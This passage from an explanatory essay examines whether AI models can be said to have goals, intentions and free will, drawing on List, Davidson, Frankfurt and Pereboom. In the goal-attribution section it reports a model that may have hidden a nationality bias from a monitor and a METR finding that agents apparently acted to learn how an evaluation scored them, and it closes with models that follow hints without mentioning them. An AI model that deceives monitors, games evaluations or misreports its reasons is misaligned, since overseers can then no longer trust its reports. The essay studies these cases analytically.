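But the likeness does not show that the models are conscious. They learned from enormous amounts of text in which people explain themselves, so we would expect them to produce similar explanations whether or not they had any experiences. And when people explain themselves falsely, they miss a cause they were not conscious of. We know the shoppers were conscious, but not because they were wrong about the stockings.

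People are also usually right about the simpler matter of what they are doing. If the driver says she is going home, she will probably arrive there. For the report test, it would be more useful to know how often a model's stated aim predicts what it does next than whether it can detect an artificial change to its activations. Lindsey warns that his injections put models in a situation unlike any they meet in training or ordinary use.

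### Why goals are hard to attribute

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is difficult at best to establish what a language model's goals and beliefs are, and that for current models there may be no definite answer. They focus on strategic deception, which is trying to make someone believe something false to achieve some result. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it carries on in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

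They find the same ambiguity in a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself to judge. During training, the model was rewarded when applicants of certain nationalities did well, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording, like Schlosser's person who is rude because of a stereotype she has absorbed. The summaries alone do not show which. If the model was hiding its bias, it should have an internal state representing the monitor being fooled, and changing that state should change the wording.

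Even when a model pursues a goal, the goal may last only as long as the instruction that produced it. GPT-4, for example, tried to make the user say "banana" because a prompt told it to. Smith and colleagues also think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceitful character intends to deceive anyone. They add that a prompt may change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere. A single conversation is therefore poor evidence of a stable aim. Observers can usually rely on what they already know about human wants when they interpret people, but they know much less about what a model would pursue in a different setting.

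Freire and colleagues call a system an "agentic tool" if it pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people determine what it is for. They use the term to acknowledge what such systems can do without implying that they have human-like intentions. It suits GPT-4 in the banana game well enough, but it is less helpful for explaining why a system did something nobody asked for.

In those cases, investigators still look for motives. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a security incident and concluded that the OpenAI agents involved seemed to have been motivated mainly by understanding how an evaluation scored them. Investigators could use Ward and colleagues' test to check this explanation by finding out whether the agents would have acted differently if they had already known how the scoring worked. If they would have acted the same way, the explanation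 is wrong, even if it fits what they wrote at the time.

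## Whether a machine could also act freely

Even if the theatre's agent hires the van intentionally, it may not do so freely. A cashier who hands over the money in the till at gunpoint acts intentionally, because she wants to stay alive, believes handing it over will keep her alive, and knows what she is doing. But she does not act freely in the ordinary sense.

A cashier who hands over money because a robber threatens to kill her is unfree, since the robber has made every alternative terrible. But she still has the ability to choose, and she used it when she decided the money wasn't worth dying for. Philosophers who ask whether machines have free will usually mean this ability. A sleepwalker temporarily lacks it, even though nobody is threatening him.

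### List's three conditions

List holds that anything has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it could take more than one course of action.
3. Causal control: its own intentional states make the difference to what it does.

He applies the same conditions to people, animals and machines. To find out whether a machine meets them, he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it as an agent that chooses and controls what it does. As with agency, he treats such reasons only as evidence, so describing a machine as choosing could be useful and still be wrong.

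List argues that anything that meets the first condition also meets the second. Political scientists who explain a vote by the voter's preferences assume that she had several parties to choose from. Likewise, anyone who says that the theatre's agent booked a van because it was cheap assumes that the agent could have booked a different one.

On this view, if intentional explanations always assume alternatives, and if acting intentionally requires the right mental causes, as Davidson thought, then anything that acts intentionally has free will, including the cashier. List says much the same about Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. In List's view, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

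Compulsion is a harder case. List says people who act out of compulsion fail at least one of the three conditions. But a man who washes his hands forty times a day does so on purpose, and we explain it by his fear of germs. If that explanation assumes he has alternatives, it is unclear which condition he fails.

One solution would be to require that a free agent can respond to good reasons for doing something else. The man would not meet this requirement, because he goes on washing even when he knows his hands are clean. The requirement would also distinguish between the two delivery robots at the corner, because only the model-based one changes course when the depot reports that the Mill Lane locker has closed.

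### What makes the difference when the robot turns

According to List, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an act if two statements are true:

1. Without the state, the person would not have performed the act.
2. With the state, she would also have performed it in other, similar circumstances.

Suppose the model-based robot plans to deliver a parcel in Mill Lane and turns left. If the parcel had been for the canal, the robot would have had a different plan and turned right, so the first statement is true of its plan. If it had been raining, or a cyclist had been passing, the robot would still have turned left, so the second statement is also true.

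A sceptic may say that the circuits caused the robot to turn left and the plan did nothing, since the plan is nothing over and above circuits, just as a person's intention is nothing over and above neurons. List replies that the exact state of the circuits fails the first test. If one dot in the camera image had been slightly darker, the circuits would have been in a different exact state, but the robot would still have turned left. The plan therefore explains the turn better than the exact state does.

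However, the test is too permissive. The model-free robot's stored value of 10 for turning left passes the test, because the robot would have turned right if that value had been below 6. So whether the robot has causal control depends on whether a stored value counts as a belief or desire.

The robot whose overheated chip jams its steering to the left also passes. Without the high rating for turning left, the chip would have stayed cool and the robot would not have turned left. On a colder day, the software would have steered it left in the normal way. So the rating makes the difference, yet the robot did not steer itself left. List allows that his conditions may need some fine-tuning. The third seems to need the same added requirement as Davidson's account, that the state guide the movement.

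### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

A common objection is that a computer in a given state with a given input can do only one thing, so it never has a choice. This is one reason for denying that Mr Y is an agent. But the same may be true of human brains, and List cites a survey in which almost 60% of philosophers held that free will is compatible with determinism. The survey doesn't settle the matter for List, because he thinks free will requires alternatives and some of these philosophers think it doesn't.

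List's solution is to distinguish levels of description. At the lowest level, a description of the robot covers the state of every circuit. At the level of agency, it covers only the robot's beliefs, desires and options. Many different circuit states fit the same description at the level of agency.

Suppose the robot wants to arrive on time and save power, and believes that its battery is about half full. Its program always sends it along the hilly route through the park if the charge is above 50% and along the street otherwise, so it takes the park at 50.1% and the street at 49.9%. Both charges count as "about half full", so a description of the robot as an agent, in terms of its goals and beliefs, leaves both routes open. List holds that alternatives at this level are the ones that matter for free action.

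Someone might object that the robot's alternatives reflect only our ignorance of its exact charge. List would answer that the higher level is the right one for explaining what agents do. But in this example a fraction of a percent of charge determines the route, and that is hardly the robot's choice. A roulette ball also has several possible futures if we say only that it is moving fast. List can exclude the ball because it has no goals, but then the case for the robot's freedom rests mostly on its intentional agency, and the alternatives add little.

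Real randomness would not help much either, although Björnsson and Shepherd found that people rated indeterministic machines as having more free will. A language model usually calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program then picks one at random. Suppose the theatre's agent gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.7 and "Wednesday" 0.3, and the draw produces "Wednesday". The agent could have booked Thursday, but it did not control the draw. If the developers switched off the random draw, the agent would always book the day with the higher probability and would seem to have more control over its bookings.

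List denies free will to thermostats and simple chess computers because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. The same probably applies to the model-free robot, with its two stored values. The theatre's agent is different. The change of van explains why it asked the movers to come at 2, but nobody can yet explain this from the model's billions of numbers. If researchers found an equally good explanation at a lower level, List's evidence that the agent has free will would weaken, even though the agent had not changed. Some of our confidence in a machine's freedom may therefore come from not knowing how it works.

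### Claims about existing machines

List leaves open whether any current AI system has free will. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, uses List's three conditions to argue that some do. He claims that language-model agents have "functional free will" and that an observer can establish this from how they behave.

Aalto University's press release *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two cases. One is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the other is a fictional military drone called Spitenik. Voyager, the only real example, chooses its own next task, writes short programs to carry it out and keeps the ones that work.

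Martela says that to understand and predict such agents, we need to assume they have free will. That seems too strong. If Voyager wants a better pickaxe and knows that it needs iron, we can predict that it will look for iron, and adding that it does so freely doesn't improve the prediction. Martela could answer, with List, that the prediction already assumes Voyager has options. But that would show only that Voyager is an agent, and "free will" would be another name for agency. List also dislikes the word "functional", because he thinks free will exists only at the level of agency and the word suggests a lesser kind of freedom than some physical kind.

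Neither of them concludes that machines are morally responsible. List thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had already proposed a way to call machines agents without attributing free will or mental states to them. Such an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. The model-free robot could meet all three conditions, because it stops for a pram, sets off for the charging station when its timer runs out, and changes its stored values when a locker closes.

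Floridi and Sanders also call such an agent morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were that nobody gets hurt, a robot that ran into a toddler because of a dirty lens would count as evil. This is an odd use of the word, and it shows how little we can learn from their account about acting on purpose. They separate morality from responsibility, so they don't have to blame the robot.

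Their disagreement with List about freedom is partly about what "free will" means. They reserve free will in the full sense for beings with special internal states. But List quotes them as saying that artificial agents "could have acted differently had they chosen differently", which is close to what he means by free will.

### Whether people think machines are free

Surveys suggest that most people don't think machines have free will. In one of the most direct studies, *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (2023), Astobiza asked 25 people in Spain about John, who is sitting in his autonomous car. In one version John isn't touching the steering wheel, and the question is whether the car acted freely. In the other he is touching it, and the question is whether John did. People attributed free will to John more consistently than to the car. But the evidence is weak because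 the sample was very small, the only possible answers were yes and no, and Astobiza did not ask people what they meant by "freely".

In *Children’s Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, Flanagan and Kushnir (2022) cite five studies, including those by Shepherd and by Monroe and colleagues, in which adults generally did not attribute free will to robots. In their own experiment, which avoided the word "free", children aged 5 to 7 and adults heard about a robot that always played science games because of its programming and a boy who always played them because he liked them, then predicted which game each would choose.

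When the science game was broken, children expected the robot to play something else, but adults did not. In a second version, the other player hated science games and cried when she had to play them. Adults expected the boy, but not the robot, to take this into account, while children were evenly divided about the robot. Adults therefore seem to think that a programmed robot has no real alternatives, even when its usual choice makes no sense. They might expect more of a language-model agent, which can usually try something else when a tool breaks.

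The children's explanations support List's decision to require alternatives. When children explained how someone was free to choose, 84% of their explanations mentioned other things the person could do, and only 4% mentioned autonomy in general.

### Goals that somebody else installed

The adults in this experiment may have thought that the robot could not be free because someone else had decided what it should do. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses a similar thought against human freedom. As IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, summarises his argument, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for his own advantage in each of four cases. Plum's decision always meets the usual conditions for free will in a deterministic world. Each case has a rough counterpart for the delivery robot:

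| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly | What could give the robot its priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates | An engineer changes them by radio just before the corner |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | An engineer wrote them into the program |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly | Developers rewarded it until it acquired them |
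| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | It came together by chance in a scrapyard |

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either, and that no one in a deterministic world is responsible.

Anyone who uses this argument to deny freedom only to machines must explain why installed goals make the robot unfree while ordinary causes leave people free, and Pereboom argues that nobody can. Some philosophers accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion, that Plum is free in all four cases. List's conditions seem to imply this, since they don't mention where an agent's goals came from. List also denies that a free agent must have controlled everything that shaped it, because nobody could have done so.

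Others look for a difference between the cases. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that Plum in the first case isn't fully an intentional agent. If so, his act isn't an example of an intentional act that lacks only freedom. A language model might also not be fully an intentional agent when experimenters reverse its choice by swapping its internal patterns for "repeat" and "switch". But training normally ends before the model acts, so the theatre's agent isn't being manipulated in this way when it books a van.

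Training gives developers more power over a machine than upbringing gives parents over a child. Developers can train several versions of a system, keep the one they like and retrain it if they change their minds. A child also has friends, teachers and books that her parents didn't choose. A machine's goals may therefore depend much more closely than a child's on what a few people want.

But power over an agent may not make its act unfree if nobody uses that power. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man who would force Jones to do something if Jones seemed about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to do it, so the man does nothing. Most people would hold Jones responsible, though he apparently could not have done otherwise. Similarly, the developer's power to retrain the theatre's agent tonight seems irrelevant to whether the agent acted freely when it made this morning's booking.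 Frankfurt's example is awkward for List, though, because it suggests that acting freely does not require alternatives.

### If nobody is free

Sceptics such as Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky deny that people have free will. If they are right, machines don't have it either, so its absence doesn't distinguish the robot from the driver. Scepticism about free will is also compatible with most of what matters for intention. Pereboom accepts that people deliberate and act for reasons, but denies that they have the kind of control that would make them deserve blame.

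List replies that the law and the social sciences assume people make choices, and that evolution would have favoured flexible decision-making. These are good reasons to believe people have the abilities in his three conditions. But an economist needs to assume only that shoppers have options, not that they deserve blame for what they buy. Pereboom could accept this assumption. He and List disagree mainly about what "free will" should mean.

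### Whether unconscious causes threaten freedom more than intention

List writes that consciousness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for free will. He thinks a system could meet his three conditions without experiencing anything, and that another could have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. But he allows that if intentional agency required consciousness, free will would too. Someone who accepts Searle's connection principle could therefore accept List's conditions and still deny that an unconscious machine is free.

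List's conditions also do not require a person to be conscious of her intention. He says an agent can weigh its options in any way, from slow deliberation to quick instinct. If the driver had not intended to go home, she would not have taken her exit, and with that intention she would have taken it even in slightly heavier traffic. On this account she took the exit freely, even though she was thinking about something else. Libet's early brain activity does not threaten free action if an intention still made the difference. Wegner's theory would threaten it only if no intention, conscious or unconscious, ever made the difference.

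Hidden motives are more of a problem. In Lumer's example, the head of a hiring committee votes against the best candidate because she unconsciously dislikes the candidate for resembling her former husband. Without the resemblance, she would have voted for the candidate, so her dislike makes the difference and List's test seems to count her as in control. Lumer considers her less free, which is more plausible, since she could not examine her motive and might have rejected it if she had known about it.

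Another of Frankfurt's theories, which Astobiza describes, explains this better. On that theory, a person has free will when she is moved by the desires she wants to be moved by. When a smoker who is trying to quit lights a cigarette, he does it intentionally, but he is moved by a desire he doesn't want to be moved by. The head of the committee cannot approve or disapprove of a motive she doesn't know she has. If Frankfurt is right, unconscious causes can threaten the freedom of an action even when the action is intentional.

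A machine could have the same problem. Suppose training has left the theatre's agent with a preference for one hire company, and the agent never mentions this preference in its file. It would still book that company's vans on purpose. To be free in Frankfurt's sense, it would have to be able to discover the preference, judge whether it wanted to act on it, and stop if it did not. That requires access to its own goals and perhaps the ability to care about them, but it doesn't obviously require experience. Current models seem to have limited access of this kind, since they follow some hints without mentioning them and usually fail to notice injected concepts.
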